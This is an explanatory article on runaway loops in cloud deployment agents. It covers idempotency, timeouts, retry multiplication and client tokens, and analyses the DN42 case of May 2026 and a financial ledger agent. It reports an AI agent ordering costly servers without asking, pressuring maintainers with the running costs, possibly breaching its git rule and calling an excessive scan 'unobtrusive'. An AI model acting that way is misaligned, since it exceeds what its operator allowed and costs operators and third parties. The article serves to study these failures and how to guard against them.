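# Runaway loops in deployment agents: how a misconfigured tool repeats costly actions while every visible instruction is obeyed

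## What a deployment agent is and when a loop runs away

A deployment agent is an AI system that creates or changes software and computing resources in a customer's live cloud account. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and databases over the internet and charge for use. A program that holds the account's credentials can order a server in one short request, usually without anyone at the provider looking at it. Engineers have long done this work by hand or with scripts, but an agent does it from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "deploy this website".

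In a runaway loop, an agent keeps repeating a costly action that no longer advances the task, and no effective limit stops it. A wrong setting in one tool can start the loop, even when there is no intruder and the model follows its instructions.

### The agent cycle

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot start a server on its own, so it needs tools, which are functions that act on the world, such as `create_server` or `check_page`. The model only writes a request that names a tool and the values to use with it. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, then runs the tool.

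Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a software package for building agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. For "deploy this website", one pass might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model its context, meaning all the text the model has to work from: the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of any earlier steps.
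2. The model produces a tool request: call `create_server`, small size, Frankfurt.
3. The harness runs the tool, which places the order with the cloud provider.
4. The tool returns a line of text, such as "server web-1 created", along with an address. The harness adds this tool result to the context and goes back to the first step.

On the second pass, the model requests a tool that copies the site's files to the server. On the third, it requests `check_page`, which returns "page loads". On the fourth, it writes "The site is live" and requests no tool, so the harness ends the job. Anthropic calls each pass a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange, from the user's message to the final reply.

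The model never inspects the server itself and usually has only the tool results to go on. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes these results as "ground truth" from the environment, which an agent needs at each step to assess its progress. The results are only as reliable as the tool. If `check_page` tests the wrong address, it returns "unreachable" for a healthy server, and the model sees the same text it would see if the server were down.

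In the basic design, the harness stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, so the model's output determines how long the run lasts. Anthropic says that without limits, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. It considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that open-ended ones, such as "improve this codebase", can run long.

### When repetition becomes a runaway loop

Looping is how agents normally work. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent fixing failing software tests. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, then runs the tests again and reports success. The agent takes four turns and runs the same command twice, the second time to confirm that the fix worked. Bigger jobs take far more turns, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. A high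 number of calls or a repeated command is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself.

A loop runs away when the repeated action costs money or leaves behind something that accumulates, repeating it no longer helps, and nothing effective stops it. An agent that creates fifty servers for a customer who ordered fifty is spending a lot, but it is doing its job. If an order for a server fails five times and the harness then halts the run, the customer has lost a little time and money, but the loop did not run away. An agent that rereads the same status page all night is a borderline case. It leaves no servers behind, but each turn incurs a fee for using the model, and enough turns become expensive.

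Progress is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because every step can succeed. If a task needs one server and the agent has created nine, each request worked, and only a comparison with the task reveals the problem. The program code often doesn't reveal it either. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes scanning agents' source code for a closely related failure, called an infinite agentic loop, but excludes cases where the lack of progress does not show in the code.

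A stopping limit is a fixed maximum on steps, time or money that code enforces, whatever the model produces. Anthropic's SDK has separate settings for the number of turns and for spending. Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, can limit turns and tokens (the small units of text used to measure a model's usage), and also lets an outside program cancel a run. A limit can end a run too early. In the example of the failing tests, a maximum of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. An instruction such as "do not create more than two servers" is not a stopping limit, because its effect depends on how the model reads it.

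The word "effective" in the definition excludes limits that measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's spending setting, for example, adds up the cost of the model's tokens, but a server rented from a cloud provider appears on a different bill. An agent could stay well under a five-dollar cap of this kind while ordering servers that cost thousands.

### Idempotent actions

How much harm a repeated action does depends heavily on how the action is defined. If a tool sets the number of servers to five, there are still five after ten calls, but if it adds five servers each time, ten calls add fifty.

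Programmers call an action f idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or f(f(x)) = f(x) for every starting state x. Setting the number of servers to five, f(x) = 5, is idempotent. Adding five servers, g(x) = x + 5, is not, because g(g(x)) = x + 10. Starting from an empty account, n calls of g leave 5n servers. AWS has illustrated the difference with a dog, which ends up clean however often you wash it but gets fat if you keep feeding it.

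Real cloud software offers both kinds of action. AWS's *DescribeAdjustmentTypes* lists `ExactCapacity` and `ChangeInCapacity` as alternatives for rules that automatically adjust the number of servers, so one word in a settings file can determine whether a system runs five servers or fifty.

Repeating a request to launch a server can create another server. On EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, terminating a server is idempotent by default but launching one is not, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*. To make a launch idempotent, the caller has to attach a client token, a unique string of up to 64 characters. AWS then ignores any later launch request with the same token. This protects against a common accident in which a program orders a server, loses the reply to a network fault and sends the order again. Without such protection, retries can create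 more resources than the customer intended, as AWS warns in the documentation of its container service.

The token prevents an agent from creating duplicate servers only if the tool attaches the same token to every request for the same server. If the tool generates a new token for each call, AWS treats a repeated request as a request for another server. The tool's author must decide in advance which requests count as being for "the same server", and the model's request may not contain enough information to tell.

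### Disobedience, attack and faulty settings

"An AI ran up a huge cloud bill" can describe quite different events. In one, the tools all work, but the agent breaks a rule by ordering a third server when its instructions allow only two. Better training might prevent that, and so might a permission system that refuses the order.

Someone can also cause the repetition deliberately. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined a denial-of-wallet attack as the intentional, continual triggering of a victim's serverless functions to run up a damaging bill. In serverless computing, a cloud provider runs small functions on demand and charges for the time they take. They knew of no publicly recorded attack at the time. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, has since reported a case in which an attacker found the public address of a service that a Google Cloud customer had published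 months earlier and flooded it with requests. By the time the customer received a budget alert the next morning, the charges had reached A$10,000. The practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Cost Dynamics of Serverless Computing* (2023) distinguished such attacks from functions that accidentally trigger themselves, and the study lists the two as separate causes of high cost.

A faulty setting can cause a runaway loop even when the agent follows every instruction and no attacker is involved. Suppose the website agent is instructed to confirm that the page loads and, if it does not, to try a fresh server. Someone has configured `check_page` with the wrong port, so the tool returns "unreachable" even though the first server works. The agent orders a fresh server, copies the files, checks again and gets the same result. Nobody has told it to delete the old servers, so they keep running and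 costing money. Training the agent to follow instructions more strictly would not help, nor would a stronger password on the account, because the error is in a configuration file outside the model's context.

Both accidents and attacks can cause runaway loops when an agent lacks limits. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent's code and can only send it ordinary requests and documents, but without limits, these can be enough to start a loop. A limit that stops an accidental loop will often stop one started by an attacker too.

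### Runaway bills before AI agents

Cloud customers had runaway loops well before anyone gave a language model account credentials. In March 2020 a startup called Milkie Way tested a program on Google Cloud that read web pages and passed the links to further copies of itself. The code had no stopping condition, so it kept looping through pages that linked to one another, and the default settings allowed 1,000 copies to run at once. According to the founder's account, *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, the bill came to just under $72,000 on a project with a budget of $7. Google later forgave the bill.

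Others have had the same problem as Milkie Way. For *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, published in the newsletter Good Tech Things, a Google Cloud employee talked to six experienced engineers about it. Four had at some point begged a provider to forgive a bill after a runaway loop, though six people is a small sample.

Providers have since built some protection against the older form of the problem. AWS (2023) introduced a guard for Lambda, its serverless service, that counts how many times one original event has triggered the same function and blocks the next run after 16. It is on by default, and AWS (2026) has extended it to all its commercial regions, citing misconfiguration and code defects as the causes of such loops. The guard relies on being able to trace every run in the chain to one event. When an agent keeps ordering servers, each order comes from new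 model output, so Lambda has no such chain to follow.

A language model can also repeat an action without sending an identical request. A simple script that gets an error either crashes or sends the same request again, and identical requests are easy to count and block. Anthropic reports that when a harness refuses a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or says that it could not proceed. The website agent might order its second server in another region and its third in a larger size, with a sensible reason each time. A client token would not catch this, because AWS returns an error if a caller reuses a token with different values but creates another server if the caller uses a new token.

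The same flexibility makes agents useful, since an agent that could only repeat itself would never have repaired those failing tests. It also lets an agent conclude that something is wrong and stop, which Milkie Way's program could not do. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude gives up rather than trying something else. An operator who relies on the model to give up has no stopping limit.

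## The DN42 case of May 2026

The most detailed public account of a deployment agent running up a cloud bill concerns DN42 (Decentralized Network 42), a private network that hobbyists run over the internet to learn how internet providers work. Participants link their machines through network tunnels and, according to the DN42 wiki, exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol, which real providers use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. On 9 May 2026, an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked to join. About a day later, its operator shut it down and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

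Lan Tian, a network engineer who takes part in DN42, published the story on 13 May in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Lan Tian could see what the agent and its operator wrote to the community but could not see the AWS account. Our information about the servers therefore comes from the agent's messages, and the operator is the source for the bill. The messages are also hard to check. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, found that the original records either require a login or are missing from the public archive.

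### From the first message to the shutdown

The agent began by asking for help. It wrote that its user wanted it to register with DN42 and connect fully "in order to create an index of the network". Newcomers register by adding files to a shared repository managed with git, a system for tracking changes to files. They submit these files in a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. The agent wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories and asked an administrator to create the files instead. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

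The maintainers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When the agent replied that it could not write code "without explicit user permission", someone told it to ask its owner. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted retelling of Lan Tian's post, the operator agreed, and the agent filed a pull request later the same day. It proposed to scan DN42's whole IPv6 address range every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second (Gbps).

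For this job the agent chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 Gbps of bandwidth, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, saying it wanted to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Community members estimated that a server rented for $5 a month would have been enough.

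A rough calculation supports them, at least for the older IPv4 addresses. DN42's wiki gives the IPv4 range as 172.20.0.0/14, which contains 262,144 addresses. If each probe is 100 bytes, an ordinary 100-megabit connection can send one to every address in about two seconds and probe a thousand ports on each address in about 35 minutes.

The IPv6 range, by contrast, is too large to scan with any realistic number of servers. It contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. At 100 Gbps, the agent could send 125 million of the same probes per second. Covering one standard subnet of 2^64 addresses would take about 4,700 years, and the range contains 2^56 such subnets. A DN42 participant estimated in the chat that one subnet would take on the order of a thousand years. When maintainers objected, the agent revised some parts of its plan and defended others.

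By then the agent had already ordered the servers. It repeatedly reminded the maintainers that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", so it had the running cost in its context. It used that cost to hurry the maintainers, when it could have deleted the servers and ordered them again once DN42 had accepted the registration.

Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" among participants in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS budget. They asked it for pointless calculations and sent it through a mock opt-out procedure that ended with it building a website listing participants' "happiness level". One maintainer directed it to a tarpit, a site that feeds endless nonsense to automated visitors. The agent reported that the page contained only random words and no feedback it could act on. This makes DN42 a less clear example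 of an accident than the size of the bill suggests, because participants were trying to make the run expensive.

The operator finally wrote on the pull request that they had stopped the agent, citing "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, the DN42 mailing list received a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with the bill given as $6,531.30. The participants refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894 and explained that the agent had deployed the same CloudFormation template many times. The card charges seem to have been the operator's first warning, and AWS's billing data can lag actual use by up to a day.

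### CloudFormation templates and stacks

CloudFormation is an AWS service for setting up many resources at once. The customer writes a template, a text file that describes the resources, such as five servers and a load balancer. CloudFormation creates them as a stack, a named group of resources that it manages together. A customer can use one template to create many stacks, such as one for testing and another for live use. *AWS Cost Optimization Best Practices*, from the training company ITU Online, recommends templates for this kind of repetition but warns that they can create duplicate environments and leave behind resources that nobody remembers to delete.

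The effect of a second deployment depends on which stack it goes to. Suppose the agent deploys its template to a stack called `scan`. If it deploys the same template to `scan` again, CloudFormation finds nothing to change, and the account still has five servers. If the agent has edited the template in the meantime, CloudFormation updates the existing resources to match. The AWS training exercise *Broken Stack* relies on this, since a coding agent has to repair the faulty stack `broken-app-stack` by updating it.

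If the agent instead deploys the template to a new stack called `scan-2`, CloudFormation creates everything from scratch while `scan` keeps running. Deploying an unchanged template is therefore idempotent, as defined in the previous section, only when the stack name stays the same.

The operator reported duplicate servers, load balancers and Lambda functions, which amounts to a copy of everything in the template. Given how CloudFormation works, this implies that the agent or its tool created a new stack each time, though neither InfoQ nor Kelly gives any stack names to confirm this. Reusing one name in several AWS regions would have had the same result, since CloudFormation treats stacks in different regions as separate.

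Nobody has established why the agent redeployed. A tool might have added the current time to the stack name on every call, or reported a failure when the deployment had worked. The agent might also have deployed a fresh copy whenever it revised its plan in response to the maintainers. The first two would be faults in the tool, while the third would be closer to poor judgement by the model. AWS CloudTrail can log the requests made in an account, and the operator's log would probably show which of these happened. Until someone publishes that log, the DN42 case is evidence that an agent can repeat a costly deployment, but not that a misconfigured tool caused it to.

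### How much of the bill the servers explain

Five servers running for 24 hours add up to 120 server-hours. If they accounted for the whole $6,531.30 bill, each would have cost $54.43 an hour. Servers with 48 virtual processors usually cost a few dollars an hour, so the five in the agent's plan can explain only a small part of the bill.

The price depends on the AWS region. Participants guessed Singapore, but *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* notes that Lan Tian's post does not state the region, so the table uses three assumed prices.

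| Assumed price per server-hour | Five servers for 24 hours | Rest of the bill | Servers running all day that would add up to the full bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $240 | $6,291.30 | about 136 |
| $3 | $360 | $6,171.30 | about 91 |
| $4 | $480 | $6,051.30 | about 68 |

The servers probably ran for less than a full day. At 13:08 Pacific time on 9 May, a participant was still joking about what to do "if a PR ever gets raised", and the operator reported the bill the next day. Any duplicates would also have started later than the original five. If the agent created them at a steady pace, the average server ran for half the time, and the agent would have needed about twice as many servers to reach that bill, between 136 and 272.

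That is a lot of large servers for a hobby project. As Kelly notes, AWS limits the resources an account can hold, and this account would have needed a very generous quota. A DN42 participant who rejected the request for donations complained of "rogue agents spinning up 30 aws servers". Thirty servers would mean six copies of the template. At $3 an hour each, they would have cost $2,160 for a full day, leaving about $4,370 unexplained, though 30 may just have been a round number.

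The other resources in the template probably added less. Lambda functions cost almost nothing when they aren't running, and load balancers have a modest hourly charge plus a fee for the traffic they handle. Data transfer, which AWS bills separately from the resources in a stack, could be a much larger charge. A server sending 20 Gbps transfers 9,000 gigabytes an hour. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, five such servers would cost $2,250 an hour, so three hours at full speed would exceed the entire bill.

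The planned scan probably did not produce this traffic. DN42's services are reachable only from inside the network, and the operator was still asking the maintainers to accept the pull request after stopping the agent. There may have been other traffic, since one section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving AWS). An itemised bill would show how much of the charge came from traffic and how much from duplicate servers. Without one, the operator's explanation is plausible, but the number of duplicates is unknown.

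The total is also uncertain. Kelly noticed that Lan Tian gives it as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another, which is probably a typing error. More seriously, the operator was asking strangers for money and had a reason to exaggerate. One participant had already written that the agent's first message set off a "scam bell", but could not see what anyone would gain from it. The reduction to $1,894 does not show what the servers truly cost either, because providers sometimes waive charges as a favour, as Google did for Milkie Way.

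### Did the agent break any instructions?

The only evidence of the agent's standing instructions is what the agent wrote about them, and it described the git rule in two ways. It first wrote that the rule prevented it from writing "any code" in git repositories, then wrote in a follow-up that it could do so with the user's explicit permission. The pull request was allowed if the second version is right and the operator did agree. Under the first version, the agent broke a written rule by filing it, although the operator could presumably lift that rule. The permission appears in the AI-assisted retelling, and outsiders could know of it only from the agent or the operator.

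The rule covered files, not spending. The agent asked before editing a registry of text files but, according to the same retelling, ordered the servers without asking. An instruction to ask before creating paid resources might have led to a different result, if the agent had followed it.

Neither InfoQ nor Kelly mentions any instruction about cost. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* states that the operator had set no rate limit, billing alarm or spending cap, but Kelly notes that the public record does not show whether the operator had set up any AWS alerts. Kelly's version is better because no outsider has seen the account's settings or the full instructions. If those instructions included something like "keep costs low", the agent broke a rule that outsiders don't know about.

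Port scans are fairly common on DN42, and many participants do not mind them. *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a copy of Lan Tian's post with a Chinese translation, summarizes the network's policy. People usually announce a scan on the mailing list first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The agent's planned rate was clearly too high under this policy. Many participants have connections of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second, and the agent proposed to send out a combined 100 gigabits per second every hour. It nevertheless described its data gathering as "unobtrusive".

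But the policy applies to scans, and the scan probably never took place. It's also unclear whether the agent had read the policy, since the maintainers had pointed it to the registration guide. Even compliance would not have limited the bill, because an agent could announce its scan, offer an opt-out and send one probe a second while a hundred idle servers ran up charges.

The claim that the agent obeyed every visible instruction mostly holds for its spending, because no reported rule limited how many servers it could create or set a point at which it should stop. The claim is less certain for the git rule, and the proposed scan plainly went against DN42's policy.

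### Who was to blame?

The operator blamed the agent, concluding that "next time a better agent is needed" (quoted by InfoQ from Lan Tian's chat logs). This conclusion has some merit. About two months earlier, another AI agent had asked to join DN42 and had filed a correct registration on its operator's instructions, although its network never connected. A more capable agent might have read the guide and noticed that the IPv6 scan was impossible. It might also have chosen a cheap server, so that even dozens of duplicates would have cost little.

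Lan Tian put more of the blame on the operator, calling them "lazy" for not reading the registration instructions. Lan Tian also wrote that no sane person would describe a scan from five 20 Gbps servers as unobtrusive, which implies that nobody reviewed the plan before the agent submitted it. Anyone who knew the network would probably have rejected it quickly.

If the operator's account of the bill is correct, a single review of the planned expense would have prevented the duplicate deployments only if it had stopped the whole project. At the prices in the table, the five planned servers would have cost between $240 and $480 a day. Approving that expense would not have prevented the repeated deployments that followed, unless each one needed separate approval. A more capable agent might also have missed the duplicates. If its tool reported every deployment as new or failed, the agent would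 have had to think to list the account's servers to discover that there were too many.

The DN42 community banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part. But in the message announcing the shutdown, the operator promised to start "a new small agent" with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The scanning limit would have protected other participants' connections, but an agent could stay within it and still create a new stack every few minutes. The restricted key could have prevented that if it did not allow the agent to create servers. Kelly found no evidence that the operator put either measure in place.

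## How a tool's configuration causes repetition

Nobody has shown what made the DN42 agent deploy its template so many times, but several ordinary settings could cause this. With most of them, the model reads an inaccurate tool result about the account, draws a sensible conclusion from it and repeats an action that had already worked. The examples here use the website agent from earlier, whose task needs only one server.

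### Success reported as failure

Cloud providers often respond to a request before they have finished the work. According to AWS, EC2 typically does this, which can make it hard to tell whether a request succeeded. A tool that creates servers therefore has to wait for the outcome, and its author has to choose a timeout, the longest time the tool will wait.

Suppose the timeout is 30 seconds, but a new server takes at least a minute to start. After 30 seconds the tool stops waiting and returns "create_server failed", but the server still starts. The model responds to the error by calling the tool again, and that call also times out. After ten calls, the customer is paying for ten servers, and the model's context contains ten failure messages.

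AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide by one of the company's engineers, warns that an action may have taken effect even though the request timed out. An accurate tool result, such as "no answer after 30 seconds, the server may exist", would give the model a reason to list the account's servers before ordering another, whereas "failed" would not.

The engineer's guide also explains how to choose a timeout. A developer decides what share of false timeouts is acceptable, such as 0.1%, and then measures how long the slowest 0.1% of requests take. This only works if the measurements come from the operation the timeout will apply to. A developer who copies a timeout from a tool that reads web pages doesn't know how often that timeout will cut off a server launch.

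### A check in the wrong place

AWS divides its service into regions, and a request to list EC2 servers covers only one. Suppose someone has set `create_server` to use Frankfurt, while `find_server` still has its default region, Virginia. The agent orders a server and reads "web-1 created", then looks for it and reads "no server named web-1". Each result is true for its region, but the model could reasonably conclude that the server failed soon after it started, and order a replacement in Frankfurt, which `find_server` won't find either.

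The same thing happens if the two tools use different accounts, or if one tool adds a prefix to names and the other searches without it. A model might detect the mismatch if the results mentioned the region and account. For example, the tool could return "No server named web-1 in Virginia" instead of "not found", a change that takes its author one line of code.

A correct check can also miss a new server for a moment. Large cloud systems take time to copy new information to all their machines, a property that engineers call eventual consistency. AWS notes that, as a result, a request that fails now may succeed shortly afterwards without being changed. "Not found" can therefore mean either that the agent should look again in a few seconds or that it will never find the server where it is looking.

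Ordinary programs usually handle this error more cautiously. Programs can send requests to AWS through a library called the AWS software development kit (SDK). According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the SDK does not retry after a "resource not found" error and returns the error to the calling program. In an agent, the error then reaches a model that can try to fix the problem by creating the missing resource.

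### A validator that rejects everything

Some harnesses pass each tool result through a validator, a program that converts it to a standard format or checks that it is complete. If a company configures the validator to require a public internet address for every server, but its new servers have only private addresses, the model receives the error "invalid server record: public address missing". It treats the server as faulty and orders another on the same private network, but every server it can create will fail the same check.

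A reported loop at a financial company began with a similar failure. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The company, which Churchill describes only as a global financial-services provider, had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger and could read and write the internal billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged field with no usable content, and the tool it called to format the record failed.

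The agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to an API, an interface that lets programs use a service, and disrupted live business transactions. The cloud charges came to about $50,000, and *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same figure. Churchill reports that no attacker was involved.

These figures imply more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. A language model usually takes a few seconds to write a tool request, so an agent that made one call per turn would probably have been too slow to reach that rate. It may have requested many calls at once, or software underneath it may have retried failed calls. Churchill describes each attempt as "another burst of paid calls", which fits either explanation, but he doesn't name the service that charged for them.

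It's also unclear whether anyone had misconfigured the formatting tool. It may have had a bug, or it may have been right to reject a damaged record. In either case, formatting the same record again would probably have given the same result. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, since there was no adversary. That may be true of tests that imitate an attacker, but programmers also routinely test what their code does with an empty field. Testing the formatting tool this way might have revealed the failure, and testing the whole agent this way might have revealed the loop.

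### New names and repeated runs

A developer may have a tool add the current time to the name of everything it creates, so that the first copy of a website is `site-0914` and the next is `site-0917`. This is convenient during testing because it prevents errors about names already in use. In a live account, it also makes the provider treat every call as an order for something new.

Changing names rarely starts a loop on its own, because something must still prompt the agent to call the tool again. If the customer asks for a different background colour, for example, the model may call `deploy_site` a second time to update the existing site. The tool creates a second copy instead and returns "deployed". Twenty small corrections then create twenty copies, and every call returns the same success message. The DN42 operator's description of the bill fits this pattern.

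The repetition can also come from outside the model. Companies often start agents from a scheduler, or use a restart rule that runs a job again if it ends with an error. Suppose the website agent finishes its work in four turns, but the harness then tries to save a log in a folder that doesn't exist and exits with an error. The restart rule runs the task again with an empty context, so the model receives the request for a website but no record of the server it already created. It reasonably infers that it has to create one.

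The harness then again fails to save the log. Each run takes only four turns and contains no repetition, so a limit on turns would never take effect. Someone who read the transcript of any single run would conclude that the agent had done its job well.

Developers face this choice when they use AWS's software package for long-running jobs, which splits a job into steps and replays them after an interruption. By default, AWS explains, a step runs at least once and runs again after any interruption, so its code has to be safe to repeat. For actions such as charging a payment card, developers can choose to run the step at most once, but then an interruption just before the charge may mean that the customer never pays. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as relatively simple to provide, and exactly-once execution as harder to guarantee.

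### Passing and permanent faults

Programs retry because many faults are temporary. A network connection drops and comes back, or a busy service rejects one request and accepts the next. But a wrong region in a settings file stays wrong until someone edits the file, so retrying doesn't fix it. A single "failed" message may not show which kind of fault occurred.

Suppose every order for a server succeeds, but the tool reports it as a failure with probability p, independently each time. The agent keeps ordering until it reads a report of success. Let E be the mean number of orders. The agent always places one order, and with probability p it starts over, so E = 1 + pE, which gives E = 1/(1 − p).

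In the timeout example, p is the share of servers that take longer to start than the tool will wait. The results below assume that a server takes between 60 and 120 seconds to start, with every time in that range equally likely.

| Timeout | p | Mean number of servers created | Chance of more than ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 108 seconds | 0.2 | 1.25 | about 1 in 10 million |
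| 90 seconds | 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 66 seconds | 0.9 | 10 | 35% |
| 60 seconds or less | 1 | no limit | 100% |

With a timeout of 108 seconds, the customer gets an average of one unwanted server for every four tasks, which a large company might not notice for months. With a timeout of 60 seconds, the loop never ends on its own. A limit of three orders per task would only lower the mean number of orders per task from 1.25 to 1.24 in the first case, but in the second it would stop the loop after three orders.

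Even if a setting stays wrong, the fault it causes can pass when conditions change between attempts. AWS's guide describes a system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after the team had put new servers into service. The first request to a new server also had to set up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds. Later requests reused the connection, and some of the requests that had timed out succeeded on a second try.

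The average failure rate can be the same whether failures are random or caused by a wrong setting. Suppose a company's monitoring shows that 20% of first attempts fail. Each attempt might have an independent 20% chance of failing, or one customer in five might have a wrong setting that makes every attempt fail. If the failed attempts are retried, 20% of the retries fail in the first case and all of them fail in the second.

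The same reasoning applies within a single run. Suppose one task in a hundred has a permanent fault, while in the others each attempt has a 20% chance of failing. After one failure, the probability that the fault is permanent is only about 5%, so a retry makes sense. That probability rises to 20% after two failures, 56% after three and 97% after five. The starting figures are invented, and the probability would rise faster with more reliable tools. But under almost any realistic figures, an agent that has failed ten times in a row has little reason to expect the eleventh attempt to work.

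### How retries multiply

A tool call often passes through several programs before it reaches the provider, and each may have its own rule for retrying. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on how large services break down, describes three layers above an overloaded database, each of which makes up to four attempts (one original and three retries). A single user click can then cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. AWS gives a figure of 243 (3⁵) for five layers with three attempts each.

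tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, applies this arithmetic to agents, where the layers might be the provider's SDK, a gateway that forwards the agent's requests, and the agent itself. With four attempts at each layer, a failed order would go like this:

1. The model requests a server. The gateway passes the request to the SDK, which tries four times and returns an error.
2. The gateway calls the SDK three more times. The provider has now received 16 requests, and the model reads its first error message.
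3. The model requests the server three more times, bringing the total to 64 requests.

By the time the provider has received 64 requests, the model has read only four error messages. If it then gives up because it judges four attempts to be a reasonable effort, it has behaved quite cautiously.

This may help to explain the ledger case. If each of the agent's attempts had set off 64 calls, it would have needed only about 235 attempts to reach 15,000, or one every 15 seconds, which a language model can easily manage. This is a guess, because Churchill's account doesn't describe the layers of software involved.

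Retries can also prolong a fault that would otherwise have passed. In Google's example, an overloaded service rejects some requests and then receives them again on top of the normal traffic. It may stay overloaded even after the original traffic has fallen. tianpan.co describes a similar problem with usage limits. An agent reaches its limit and retries, but the retries count towards the limit too, so for the rest of the session it uses up the user's allowance without completing any work.

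The usual advice is to retry in one place only. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends this and also warns against retrying calls that are not idempotent. tianpan.co suggests a maximum of two or three retries for any operation, counted across all layers. An engineer can turn off retries in the SDK and the gateway by changing a number, but there is no such setting for the model, which decides afresh at each turn whether to try again.

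### Request tokens

A provider needs client tokens to recognize a repeated order, because two identical orders may both be genuine. *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (AWS, 2021) announced an article on this problem by Malcolm Featonby, an AWS engineer. A passage that readers saved on the annotation service Hypothesis points out that a customer may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers to let the caller state its intention by choosing the token. The token also appears in the provider's logs, so an investigator can see which requests belonged together.

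A tool's author can build the same protection into a tool. According to AWS, its code library Powertools records an identifying key, a status, the response and an expiry time for each request. When a request arrives with a key already marked as complete, the library returns the saved response without repeating the action. In the timeout example, the second order then creates no server, and the model finally receives the response "web-1 created".

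The protection depends on who creates the token. If the caller leaves it out, as AWS's *clientToken* explains for one type of request, the SDK generates one automatically. This covers retries within the SDK but not a new call from the gateway or the model, which gets a new token. Suppose that all 64 requests in the earlier example reach the provider and work, but every reply gets lost. The number of servers then depends on where the token comes from:

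| Who creates the token | Servers created by 64 requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 |
| The SDK, once per call from the gateway | 16 |
| The gateway, once per request from the model | 4 |
| The harness, once per task | 1 |

A token for each task may still allow repeats if a restart rule counts every run as a new task. It's safer to derive the token from something that stays the same, such as the customer's order number followed by "server 1". The rest of the request should not affect the token, because the model may change the server's size or description between attempts. AWS similarly advises developers using Powertools to have the library compare only the part of a request that matters if other parts always change. An order for two servers needs two tokens, ending in "server 1" and "server 2", or the second server will never be created.

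Tokens also expire. Another AWS reference page titled *clientToken* gives a lifetime of eight hours for the token it describes. If a faulty agent repeated that request every five minutes, it could create 288 resources a day without a token and only about three with one. However, a job that runs once a day would get no protection, because the token would expire between runs.

Tokens are also limited by location. On EC2, a token prevents duplicate launches only within one region or, if the caller has chosen an availability zone (a separate group of data centres inside a region), only within that zone. AWS states that the same token can launch more servers in other zones or regions. An agent that reads "failed" and sensibly tries the next zone could therefore create a server in each one, even though its tool uses tokens correctly.

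A token also doesn't fix a faulty check. If `find_server` looks in Virginia for a server in Frankfurt, the agent can keep repeating its order with the same token, each time reading "web-1 created" and then, from the check, "no server named web-1". The customer pays for one server instead of hundreds, but the agent keeps going, and each model turn still costs money.

### Names, desired states and error messages

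For some resources, a fixed name can prevent duplicates as a token does, but without expiring. If the provider allows only one resource called `site-4711`, a second attempt to create it fails. The tool should choose the name, because a model that reads "name already in use" may pick `site-4711-b`. The tool should also treat that error as a sign that the resource exists and return its details. Fixed names do not prevent duplicate EC2 servers, because several servers can share a name.

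Another option is to give the agent a tool that takes a desired state, such as "order 4711 has one server", instead of one that adds a server. The tool compares this state with the account and creates only what is missing, so it is idempotent as long as it can detect what already exists. If it checks the wrong region, it finds zero servers and creates one on every call, so the tool now causes the repetition instead of the model. A setting such as AWS's `ExactCapacity` is safer because the provider counts the servers.

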